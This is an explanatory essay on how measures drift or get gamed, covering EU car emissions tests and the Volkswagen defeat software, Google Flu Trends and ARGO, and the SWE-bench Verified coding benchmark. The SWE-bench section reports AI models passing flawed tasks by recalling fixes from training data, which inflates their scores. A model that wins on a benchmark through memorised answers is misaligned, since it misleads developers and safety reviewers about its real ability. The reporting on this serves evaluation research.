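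The researchers' combined estimate of the gap between laboratory and real-world emissions rose from about 8% in 2001 to 40% in 2016, and was 39% in 2017. The 2017 gap was 42% for company cars and 36% for private cars, partly because company car drivers spend more time on motorways and have less reason to save fuel. The researchers used records from the German website Spritmonitor.de, which cover every year, to estimate average emissions for the whole EU. The gaps below are based on those estimates.

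| Year | Official (g/km) | On the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
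| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

People who log their fuel use may not be typical drivers. But a constant bias would not create a trend, and their results closely matched those of a German household survey designed to be representative. The logs therefore worked well as an audit measure.

The gap grew by about one percentage point a year until 2007 and by about three a year from 2008 to 2015. The faster growth began at about the time the EU introduced binding limits, as one would expect if the pressure to meet them was responsible.

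The limits still reduced emissions on the road. Between 2007 and 2015, road emissions fell by 16 g/km, after barely changing in the previous six years. Official emissions fell by 39 g/km over the same period, so about 40% of the official improvement was real. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the owner of a new car spent about €400 a year more on fuel than the official value implied, and cite an estimate that 11 governments lost about €10 billion in car taxes in 2016 because of the gap between official and road emissions.

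### Where the gap came from

According to studies that Tietge and colleagues cite, more than half of the gap came from tolerances and flexibilities that the rules allowed carmakers in the laboratory. A carmaker could, for example, declare a value up to 4% below the one measured and start the test with a fully charged battery.

In another study, the settings of the rollers, known as road load coefficients, accounted for more than a third of the gap. Carmakers supplied these settings, based on tests of how quickly a car slows when it coasts. Independent laboratories that repeated the tests found more resistance than the carmakers had reported. With lower resistance on the rollers, the engine burns less fuel in the test. The two shares come from separate studies and may overlap, so they cannot simply be added.

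New technology explains a smaller part of the gap between test and road emissions. Air conditioning and entertainment systems became standard equipment, but the test was still run with them switched off. This is drift, because carmakers fitted them to please buyers and the test was not updated. Stop/start systems, which switch the engine off when the car is stationary, save fuel on the road, but they save more in the test because the car is stationary for so much of it.

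Changes in driving style and the greater use of biofuels do not explain why the gap grew. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker launched a new generation of a model or gave it a major facelift, and drivers are unlikely to have changed their habits at those same times.

After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Carmakers had already met that year's target and did not face another until 2020, so they were under less pressure. They may also have used up most of the available flexibilities, and buyers were turning away from diesel cars, which had larger gaps. Tietge and colleagues could not determine how much each factor contributed.

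### The Volkswagen software

The Volkswagen scandal involved an illegal method and a different measurement, that of nitrogen oxides, which are polluting gases that damage the lungs. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the emission controls fully only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

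Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the discrepancy by driving some of these cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The ICCT had commissioned the work, and *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens* mentions the ICCT's part in uncovering the cheating. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

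Regulators need tighter test procedures to limit how far carmakers can legally exploit the rules, because fines do little against a company that has broken none. A tighter laboratory procedure would not have stopped Volkswagen, however, because its engineers could have programmed the software to detect the new test too. Catching such software requires measurements that it cannot be programmed to expect, taken on the road or without warning. Heavy penalties are also necessary, because inspectors will miss some cheating, and a company that only had to repair the cars they caught would lose little by cheating.

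### Four changes to the system

The EU's main answer to the CO2 gap was a new laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. The test lasts about 30 minutes and covers 23 kilometres, with higher speeds and fewer stops than the old test. It also has stricter rules for setting the rollers and accounts for the weight of optional equipment. In 2017 the ICCT expected the WLTP to halve the gap but warned of new loopholes, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017).

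For nitrogen oxides and some other pollutants, the EU added the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, in which a car carries a portable gas analyser on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, through towns, countryside and motorways. It became compulsory for most new cars by September 2019, though at first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Traffic and weather vary between trips, which makes the test much harder for software to recognise. But RDE sets no limit for CO2. Peter Mock of the ICCT argued in 2017 that CO2 needed an on-road test too, with a "not-to-exceed limit for the real-world gap".

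A 2019 law then required national authorities to test cars already in use to verify their official CO2 values. This makes it harder for carmakers to submit a specially prepared car for approval and sell less efficient ones. In the United States, independent checks of cars on the road had been standard for years. An ICCT researcher quoted in Brave New Europe's *ICCT* linked these checks to a much smaller rise in the American gap, though the two markets also differ in other ways.

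The most far-reaching change is the on-board fuel consumption meter, which the EU has required in new cars with combustion engines since 2021. It records the car's lifetime fuel use and distance travelled. Garages read the meters during servicing unless the owner objects, and inspectors have had to collect the readings at roadworthiness tests since May 2023. Some cars already transmit the readings wirelessly. All new models must do so under the Euro 7 standard, which began to apply on 29 November 2026.

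The meter covers every journey, so software has no separate test to detect. A dishonest carmaker could still tamper with the meter, so carmakers must demonstrate its accuracy when a model is approved and in later production checks.

### The gap under the new test

The new test, WLTP, at first narrowed the gap between official and road emissions. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses drivers' logs to estimate that the average gap for cars registered in 2018 was 30% with NEDC values and only about 8% with WLTP values. The gap then grew again, reaching 14% for cars registered in 2022, according to ICCT findings reported by Clean Energy Wire (2024). Official emissions had fallen by 7.3% since 2018, but road emissions had fallen by only 2.3%.

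The 8% gap for 2018 may have been too low a starting point. The EU planned to calculate later targets from carmakers' early WLTP results, so for a while carmakers had an incentive to report high values, which made the gap smaller. The ICCT's *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values* (2020) called the 2018 figure preliminary and predicted that it would change for models approved from 2019. Some of the growth since then may therefore be a return to normal after carmakers stopped reporting cautiously high values.

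Later estimates of the growth are also smaller. Díaz and colleagues changed their conversion factors and their rules for discarding implausible readings, and then found a gap of 11 to 12% in drivers' logs for cars registered from 2021 to 2023, with no further growth in 2024. Data from the on-board meters of about 8 million cars show a larger gap, 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. Company cars probably explain the difference, because they make up around 60% of new registrations but are rare in the drivers' logs.

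A rise of one point is weak evidence of a trend. The meter data cover only 13% of the relevant cars registered in 2023, and without weighting by each model's sales, that year's gap would be about 23%. Differences between brands are much clearer, with an average gap of 9% for Toyota and 26% for both Renault and Fiat.

Even excluding zero-emission vehicles such as battery-electric cars, official average emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023. Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 1%. That estimate is probably too low, because it uses drivers' logs for 2018 and meters for 2023, and the gap between official and road emissions is five to seven percentage points larger when measured by meters. By a rough calculation, using the same source for both years would give a fall of around 6%, still far less than the official 16%.

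The EU has also asked the European Commission, its executive, to assess a way of correcting each carmaker's results for its real emissions from 2030. Under the ICCT's proposal, a carmaker whose gap grew would face a proportionally lower target. If cars with an official value of 100 g/km emitted 116 g/km on the road at first and 120 g/km a few years later, the target would fall by about 3%. Carmakers would then gain nothing by widening the gap, but they would have a new reason to manipulate the meters, so independent checks would matter more.

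### Plug-in hybrids

All the percentages for individual brands and for the meters above leave out plug-in hybrids. Including them raises the average gap for 2021 to 2023 from 18% to 47%. A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, and a combustion engine that takes over when the battery runs down. The WLTP measures emissions in both modes and combines them:

official CO2 = U × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − U) × (CO2 in engine mode).

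U is the utility factor, the share of the distance that regulators assume the car will travel in battery mode. They calculate it from the car's electric range, so it does not depend on how often its owner plugs it in. In LeRaffl's example, a car emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 g/km on petrol. Its official value is 40 g/km with a utility factor of 75% and 120 g/km with a factor of 25%.

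The first meter readings showed that the assumed factors were far too high. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631 on the evolution* (2024) found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted an average of 139.4 g/km of CO2 on the road, about 3.5 times their official average of 39.6 g/km and only 23% less than conventional cars. The sample of about 124,000 plug-in hybrids came mostly from a few carmakers, but later and larger samples gave similar results. The main reason for the gap is that owners drive on electricity much less than the formula assumes. A study announced in Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles in real-world driving* also found this. For example, a company-car driver whose employer pays for petrol has little reason to charge the car at home.

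The gap has since widened. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, analyses meter data from 220,000 cars. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 g/km on the road, compared with an official average of 24 g/km. Emissions on the road had hardly changed since 2021, so the ratio rose from 3.5 to six almost entirely because the official values fell. Longer electric ranges probably explain much of that fall, because the official calculation gives a car with a bigger battery a higher utility factor even if its owner never plugs it in.

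### The correction and its postponement

In 2023 the EU decided to lower the utility factors in two steps, from 2025 and from 2027. According to Auto Express, the official emissions of one plug-in hybrid, the BMW X1, were about 45 g/km under the original factors, rise to 96 g/km under the 2025 ones and would be about 122 g/km under the 2027 ones. For a car that emits 160 g/km on petrol and nothing on its battery, those values would correspond to utility factors of 72%, 40% and 24%.

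Carmakers campaigned against the second step, because higher official values would make their fleet targets harder to meet. In March 2026 the car and parts industries wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking for a freeze. In the letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), they argue that a "technology-neutral approach" is essential for cutting emissions and keeping industry strong. The engine manufacturer Horse Powertrain makes a similar case in *How tighter PHEV utility factor requirements will harm the auto industry*, predicting dramatic consequences for European carmaking.

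The second step was due to begin for newly approved models on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing it until 1 January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. The change would apply retroactively from 29 November, and these cars would keep the 2025 factors in the meantime. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that the Commission would update the factors regularly from 2030, using data from the road. Member states' representatives are due to vote on the proposal on 8 December, and the European Parliament can also object.

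The Commission says the delay will give carmakers "temporary short-term flexibility" to invest in better plug-in hybrids and will encourage longer electric ranges, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The German carmakers' association welcomed the delay, saying it would help suppliers in particular. T&E had already urged the EU to reject such a change, arguing that the factors exist to make official values match reality and that carmakers want to delay investing in fully electric cars.

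A freeze would leave a gap smaller than sixfold, because that figure comes from cars registered before the 2025 correction. If the X1 is typical, official values have at least doubled for cars approved under the new factors. Carmakers also need time to plan, although they have known about the second step since 2023. The argument about range is less convincing. A longer range lets people drive further on electricity, but between 2023 and 2024 the official values of new plug-in hybrids fell by about 15% while their emissions on the road rose by 5%. Until owners charge their cars more often, a rule that rewards range will mostly lower official values rather than emissions on the road.

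The second step would have been to recalibrate by re-estimating the relation between the official value and real emissions, using data the meters already provide every year. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, notes that regulators could even base the rules on these readings instead of on test cycles. Under the Commission's proposal, the longer-range cars would keep the 2025 factors for another three years, regardless of the meter readings.

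## Estimating influenza from internet searches

Google Flu Trends was a website that estimated how much influenza was circulating from people's Google searches. It launched in the United States in November 2008 and later expanded to 29 countries. Nobody stood to gain from a higher or lower flu estimate, whereas carmakers profit from low emissions results. The estimates were still first far too low and then far too high, mostly because of drift.

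The official American figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, about 2,700 health centres report the percentage of patient visits that were for influenza-like illness, a loose set of symptoms that includes high fever. The CDC takes one to two weeks to collect and publish the reports. People often search for their symptoms as soon as they fall ill, so Google could estimate the same percentage with a delay of about a day.

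### Choosing 45 searches from 50 million

Google's engineers began with weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches in the United States since 2003. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place that week, so that growth in the use of Google would not look like an epidemic. For each search they then fitted the model

logit(I) = α logit(Q) + error,

where I is the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, Q is that search's share of all searches, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Both shares are small, so a 10% rise in Q implies a rise of roughly 10α% in I.

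The engineers fitted the model separately in nine regions, each time leaving out a quarter of the weeks and checking how well it predicted them. They ranked the searches by their average correlation with the official figures and found that adding together the top 45 gave the best predictions. The final model's estimates had an average correlation with the official figures of 0.90 over the years used for fitting and 0.97 over 42 later weeks they had set aside.

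That second figure offers limited reassurance because the fitting data covered 128 weeks but only four winters, and many searches rise every winter for reasons unrelated to flu. Searches about high school basketball, for example, ranked in the top 100, though not in the top 45. The weeks set aside for testing included only one more ordinary winter, so a search that simply followed the seasons would have fit those weeks too. Choosing the best of 50 million candidates also favours searches that fit by chance, so some regressional failure was likely from the start.

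### The 2009 pandemic

In spring 2009, when seasonal flu is normally over, a new strain, swine flu, reached the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured how far the official figures and Google's estimates each rose above their usual level for the time of year. In the first wave, Google's model picked up only 3% of the excess illness in the official figures. At the peak in New York City, 14.3% of emergency department visits were for influenza-like illness, while Google's highest estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

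Even so, the estimates correlated closely with the official figures nationally, with an R² of 0.91. Correlation ignores scale, so an estimate that always rises a tenth as much as it should can still have a perfect correlation. Correlation also depends heavily on which weeks are included. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, found a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave after leaving out two weeks of intense news coverage, which included the national peak.

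Cook and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, which made up almost half of the search volume in the model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than expected from the number of doctor visits, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the visits well. The official figures may also have shifted, because people with mild symptoms were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks.

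In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 searches instead of about 40. Only 11 searches were in both models. Searches about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69% of the volume. The new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with the official figures for the first wave, but the engineers had used that wave to fit the model. The autumn wave was a fairer test, and the model did well. The correlation was 0.985, and the model estimated a peak of 7.1%, compared with an official 7.7%.

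Later work supports the suspicion that the original method had partly been detecting winter. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, used a public Google tool that finds searches whose volume matches a given series. When they entered official flu figures up to March 2009, the matches included basketball standings, college spring break dates and a ski resort. When they entered figures up to May 2010, almost all the matches were about flu or its symptoms. The later figures included the pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season and so made it possible to tell flu searches from winter ones.

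### Two years of overestimates

Google's engineers evaluated the 2009 model after each season and left it unchanged because it was doing well, according to *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues), the company's own account of what went wrong. Cook and colleagues, however, wrote that Google updated its models every year. By August 2011 the 2009 model had begun to overestimate flu. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that it did so in 100 of the 108 weeks to 1 September 2013. The estimate was 65% too high in the first week of 2012, but flu was rare that winter, so the error was only 1.1 percentage points and attracted little attention.

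The error was obvious the following winter, when Google's estimates made a moderately severe season look like the worst in more than a decade. For the week beginning 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for influenza-like illness, while the official figure was 4.52%. Google's estimates peaked three weeks after the official figures, and by Olson and colleagues' measure, its estimate of the season's excess illness was 2.7 times too high.

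In tests on data up to 2013, Google's estimates were wrong by an average of 0.486 percentage points. A forecast based only on earlier official figures and the time of year was more accurate, with an average error of 0.311 points. Adding Google's estimates to that forecast reduced the error to 0.232 points, so the searches still contained useful information that Google was extracting badly.

### News coverage or changes to the search engine

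Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which they thought had led healthy people to search for flu. Their software removed sudden spikes in searches, which usually lasted three to seven days after a news story, but it was not designed for a surge that lasted all season. They had seen the effect on a small scale in 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the model's search terms and searches for it immediately rose. Google kept the list of terms secret partly for this reason.

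Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause. They argue that it does not explain the large percentage errors of the previous winter, and that the 2009 model had performed well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and during swine flu, when coverage was probably at least as heavy. But Google had fitted the model to data from the bird flu scare and the first swine flu wave, which weakens the second argument. Only the model's good performance in autumn 2009 is real evidence that it could stay accurate during a panic.

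They think changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be prompted to search for treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would return possible diagnoses. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell closely with the errors in Google's estimates.

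Suppose 2% of doctor visits are for influenza-like illness and the model estimates this correctly, with α = 1. Google then adds a suggestion that leads one in four people who search for flu to make a second flu search. Flu searches rise by 25%, and the estimate rises to about 2.5%, although no more people are ill. The error lasts as long as the suggestion stays. This is drift in the measuring system, because Google's programmers made the change to improve the search engine for users and had no interest in moving the flu estimate.

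How long the errors lasted is the best evidence for whether news coverage or the new feature caused them. A news story should cause a temporary surge, while a permanent new feature should raise estimates almost every week, as happened from August 2011. But a constant increase would not explain why the error grew from 65% in January 2012 to 134% a year later. News coverage could explain some of that growth.

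Google's own tests are consistent with a mixture of causes. Refitting the same model to data up to 2012 would have lowered the worst estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%, so about two-fifths of the error came from failing to update the model. Elastic Net, a method that gives each search its own weight, produced an estimate of 5.82%. The model in use added the searches together, so a surge in one popular search could raise the whole estimate. The engineers tried these alternatives after seeing how the season had turned out, so the figures may overstate how much they would have helped.

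Neither test shows why the searches surged. Google never published the full list of searches in the model. This kept curious readers from skewing the estimates, but it also kept other researchers from checking whether the listed searches rose after particular changes to the search engine. Google could have answered at least part of the question by showing the new suggestions to a random half of users and comparing the two groups' later searches.

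### The end of the public estimates

In autumn 2013 Google switched to Elastic Net and began reducing the influence of searches during heavy news coverage. Lazer and colleagues reported that the estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and that the estimated peak was about 30% too high. The average error was 0.21 percentage points, not significantly better than the 0.23 from a forecast that used only earlier official figures and the time of year. When they combined Google's estimates with earlier official figures and Google's recent errors, the average error fell to 0.085 points, though this result covers only about thirty weeks.

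In October 2014 Google launched a new US model that "takes official CDC flu data into account as the flu season progresses" (SiliconANGLE, 2014). The model ran for one season. In August 2015 Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the company would stop running its own website and instead give search data to the CDC and to research groups, including those at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital. According to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, Google said the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data.

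### How ARGO recalibrates every week

Yang and colleagues' model, ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data), was a more thorough repair. It estimates the current week's official figure from the previous 52 weeks of official figures and the current volume of 100 searches:

y_t = μ + Σ α_j y_(t−j) + Σ β_i X_(i,t) + error.

Here y_t is the logit of the official percentage in week t, y_(t−j) is the same quantity j weeks earlier, and X_(i,t) is the logarithm of the volume of search i. The weights α_j and β_i show how much each past official figure and each search matter, respectively. ARGO re-estimates all the weights every week from the latest 104 weeks of data. If people start making a search for reasons unrelated to flu, its weight should shrink.

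ARGO has to estimate 153 numbers from 104 weeks of data, so ordinary regression has no unique answer. It therefore adds a penalty proportional to the total absolute size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. It used an average of 14 of the 100 search terms each week.

Yang and colleagues tested ARGO on the period from March 2009 to July 2015, giving it only the official figures available before each week it estimated. They compared it with the flu estimates Google was publishing in July 2015, after its October 2014 revision. The table gives each method's root mean square error divided by the error from repeating the previous week's official figure. A value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than repeating that figure.

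| Period | ARGO | Google Flu Trends | Last three official figures | Google plus last three official figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.61 | 2.22 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 2010–11 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 0.81 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| 2012–13 | 0.69 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| 2013–14 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2014–15 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

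Over the whole period, ARGO's error was a little over a quarter of Google's. This comparison somewhat favours ARGO, because Google had to publish its estimates live, while Yang and colleagues designed ARGO after most of these seasons were over. The last column is a fairer comparison, because those estimates were also retrospective and came from a model refitted on a two-year window. Adding recent official figures to Google's single estimate removed most of its error, but ARGO's error was still smaller, probably because ARGO could reweight individual searches and use a full year of official figures.

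ARGO also made mistakes when conditions changed suddenly. It underestimated flu activity at the start of the 2009 pandemic, then gave more weight to searches the following week. In the 2012–13 season it missed the peak by a week.

### Choosing the length of the window

A short window adapts quickly, but it leaves little data for estimating the weights. Suppose there is only one weight, that its true value drifts by δ a week, and that each week's data give an estimate of it with a random error of standard deviation s. Averaging the last W weeks gives an expected squared error of about

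s²/W + (δW/2)².

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the window gets longer. The second is the error from using old data, since the average week in the window is about W/2 weeks old. The total is smallest when W = (2s²/δ²)^(1/3).

If the weekly error is 20% and the weight drifts by 0.2% a week, the best window is about 27 weeks, with a typical error of 4.7%. An 8-week window raises the error to 7.1%, mainly because of noise, and a 104-week window raises it to 10.6%, mainly because of drift. If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would be about 126 weeks.

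A real flu model needs a longer window than this example suggests, because it has many weights to estimate and a window of less than a year might not include an epidemic. Yang and colleagues chose two years, which always includes two winters. That is a sensible choice, but they did not report results for other lengths, and nobody has shown that it is the best one. Even with 104 weeks of data, their tests for choosing the penalties were "highly noisy", so they used the same penalty for searches and official figures.

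A model fitted to a long window also adapts slowly to a sudden change. Six months after Google alters its search engine, three-quarters of the data in a two-year window still predates the change. ARGO reduces the resulting error by including recent official figures, which keep the estimate near the last known level while the weights on the searches adjust.

### Relying on the official count

These repairs were possible only because the CDC kept counting doctor visits. If a health department had replaced its slow reports with Google's free daily estimates in 2009 to save money, it could not have known in January 2013 that Google's estimate of 10.56% was more than twice the true share of visits. It would also have had no recent data to correct the model.

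This limits the use of such estimates where they would be most valuable. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, suggested they could be "incredibly helpful" in countries with no official flu tracking. But Copeland and colleagues say Google could launch the original service only where official figures existed. A model built for another country might work at first, but without official figures nobody could tell when it had stopped working.

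The official figures need checking too, since they count visits to doctors rather than infections. ARGO is trained to predict those figures, so if worried people with mild colds visit clinics in large numbers, its estimates will reproduce the resulting error. Laboratory tests on a sample of patients can show how many of them have flu.

Faster official figures would also reduce the need for a proxy. New York City's emergency departments already reported influenza-like illness with a delay of about a day, and Olson and colleagues argue that this system was as fast as Google's and more accurate. Several of them worked for the city's health department, which runs the system, but the one-day delay still weakens the main argument for using searches there.

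Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot* describes a later Google research paper on a method that uses a language model to summarise searches and then estimates American flu rates from the summaries alone. The researchers report that it matches or beats more complex combinations of models. However, it does not use recent official figures, which helped ARGO recover from sudden changes. Its accuracy on past flu seasons is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform if Google changed its search engine again, and detecting such a failure would still require the official count.

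## Measuring coding ability with SWE-bench

Developers have no official measure of how well AI models write software, whereas flu researchers could check Google's estimates against an official count. Developers instead rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. From 2024 until early 2026, the standard benchmark for coding was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real programs. Some of its tests rejected correct answers, models had seen some of the answers in training, and scores had risen so high that these faults could determine which model ranked first. OpenAI, which had assembled the set, stopped using it and recommended a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

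### How a task works

Many open-source projects keep a public record of their work on the website GitHub. A user reports a problem, known as an issue, and a programmer submits a code change that fixes it, often with new tests. The original SWE-bench, built in 2023, consists of resolved issues from 12 projects written in the Python programming language, each paired with the change that resolved it.

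OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the scoring works. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes its own change. The change then has to pass two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group already passes and should still pass after the change, which checks that the change has not broken something else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it gets credit for.

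SWE-bench is meant to measure how well a model can do software engineering on its own. The score is a proxy for that ability, and the tests are a proxy for a correct repair. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change and did not have to consider other changes that might have solved the same problem.

### From 1,699 problems to 500

Faults in the original SWE-bench made models look less capable than they were. Some tests were so specific that they rejected correct repairs. Some issues were so vague that a model could reasonably interpret them in a way the tests did not allow. Other tests failed for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as the version of Python on the computer.

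In 2024 OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three engineers judged each problem independently, and OpenAI filtered out those with the faults above. It published the resulting 500 as SWE-bench Verified that August. AI companies soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a model. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what precautions a new model needs, so a misleading score could affect those decisions.

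### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by limits of the models or by flaws in the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

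OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. The percentages imply these numbers of tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
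| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

A narrow test accepts only one way of writing the solution. For example, one issue was about a diagram-drawing tool that ignored the type hints in Python code, which are notes about what kind of data a function expects. The programmer who fixed this happened to create a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, though the issue never mentions it. A model that fixes the tool without creating a function of that name fails before the tests start.

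A wide test checks for things nobody asked the model to do. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original programmer fixed three problems in a single change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 often failed them. Unfair tests are one reason a model fails, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks probably have far fewer unfair tests, since o3 passed them reliably. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, which is best read as a minimum. Choosing tasks that o3 often failed also made it hard to find tests too weak to catch a wrong answer, because models usually pass tasks with weak tests.

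If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model was less than three percentage points below that, a difference of about 14 tasks. This is a form of extremal failure. The benchmark had contained the flawed tasks since 2024. When the best models failed half the benchmark, there were still plenty of sound tasks left on which a better model could score higher, but there were almost none once scores neared 83.6%.

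### Fixes recalled from training data

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new setting called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django might have added a setting with this name around version 4.1. This is correct according to Django's release notes, but there was little in the issue or the old code to suggest that name.

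Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because developers train models on public code, and the tasks, the fixes and the projects' release notes are all public.

To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answers and could use up to 15 turns to try to get each model to reveal them, adjusting its approach along the way. Another model graded how much each reply revealed. For the most serious cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff read the examples the company published. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's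 comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce details of both the description and the fix.

This is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not show how many points contamination added to any model's score. OpenAI did not publish the share of the 500 tasks that each model could recall, and a model that recalled a fix under persistent questioning might have been able to solve the task anyway. The passes on nearly impossible tasks are better evidence that memory affected scores, since it is hard to see how else a model could have met the tests' requirements.

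This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model solves all 418 sound tasks and none of the flawed ones, which gives it a score of 83.6%. Another solves only 390 sound tasks but passes 31 flawed ones through memorization. It scores 84.2% and ranks first, although it solved 28 fewer sound tasks.

Contamination raises the score without improving skill, so it looks like causal failure. But the label depends partly on why the material was in the training data. If a developer collected public code to build a better model, with no aim of raising the score, the decay is closer to drift. If a developer trained on the tasks deliberately, the failure is also adversarial. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that such labels require evidence of the mechanism and not just the symptom. OpenAI's evidence shows that models had memorized answers, but not whether anyone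 intended them to.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had concluded that score gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adopted it for its public dashboard of AI progress. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI's questioning procedure had found contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

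SWE-bench Pro was therefore better on the point OpenAI had checked. But Scale AI had built it in much the same way, by automatically collecting changes and tests from the history of software projects, and OpenAI audited those tests only after recommending the benchmark.

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In the first, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). The second review, in which five software engineers examined each task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's overall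 estimate was about 30%.

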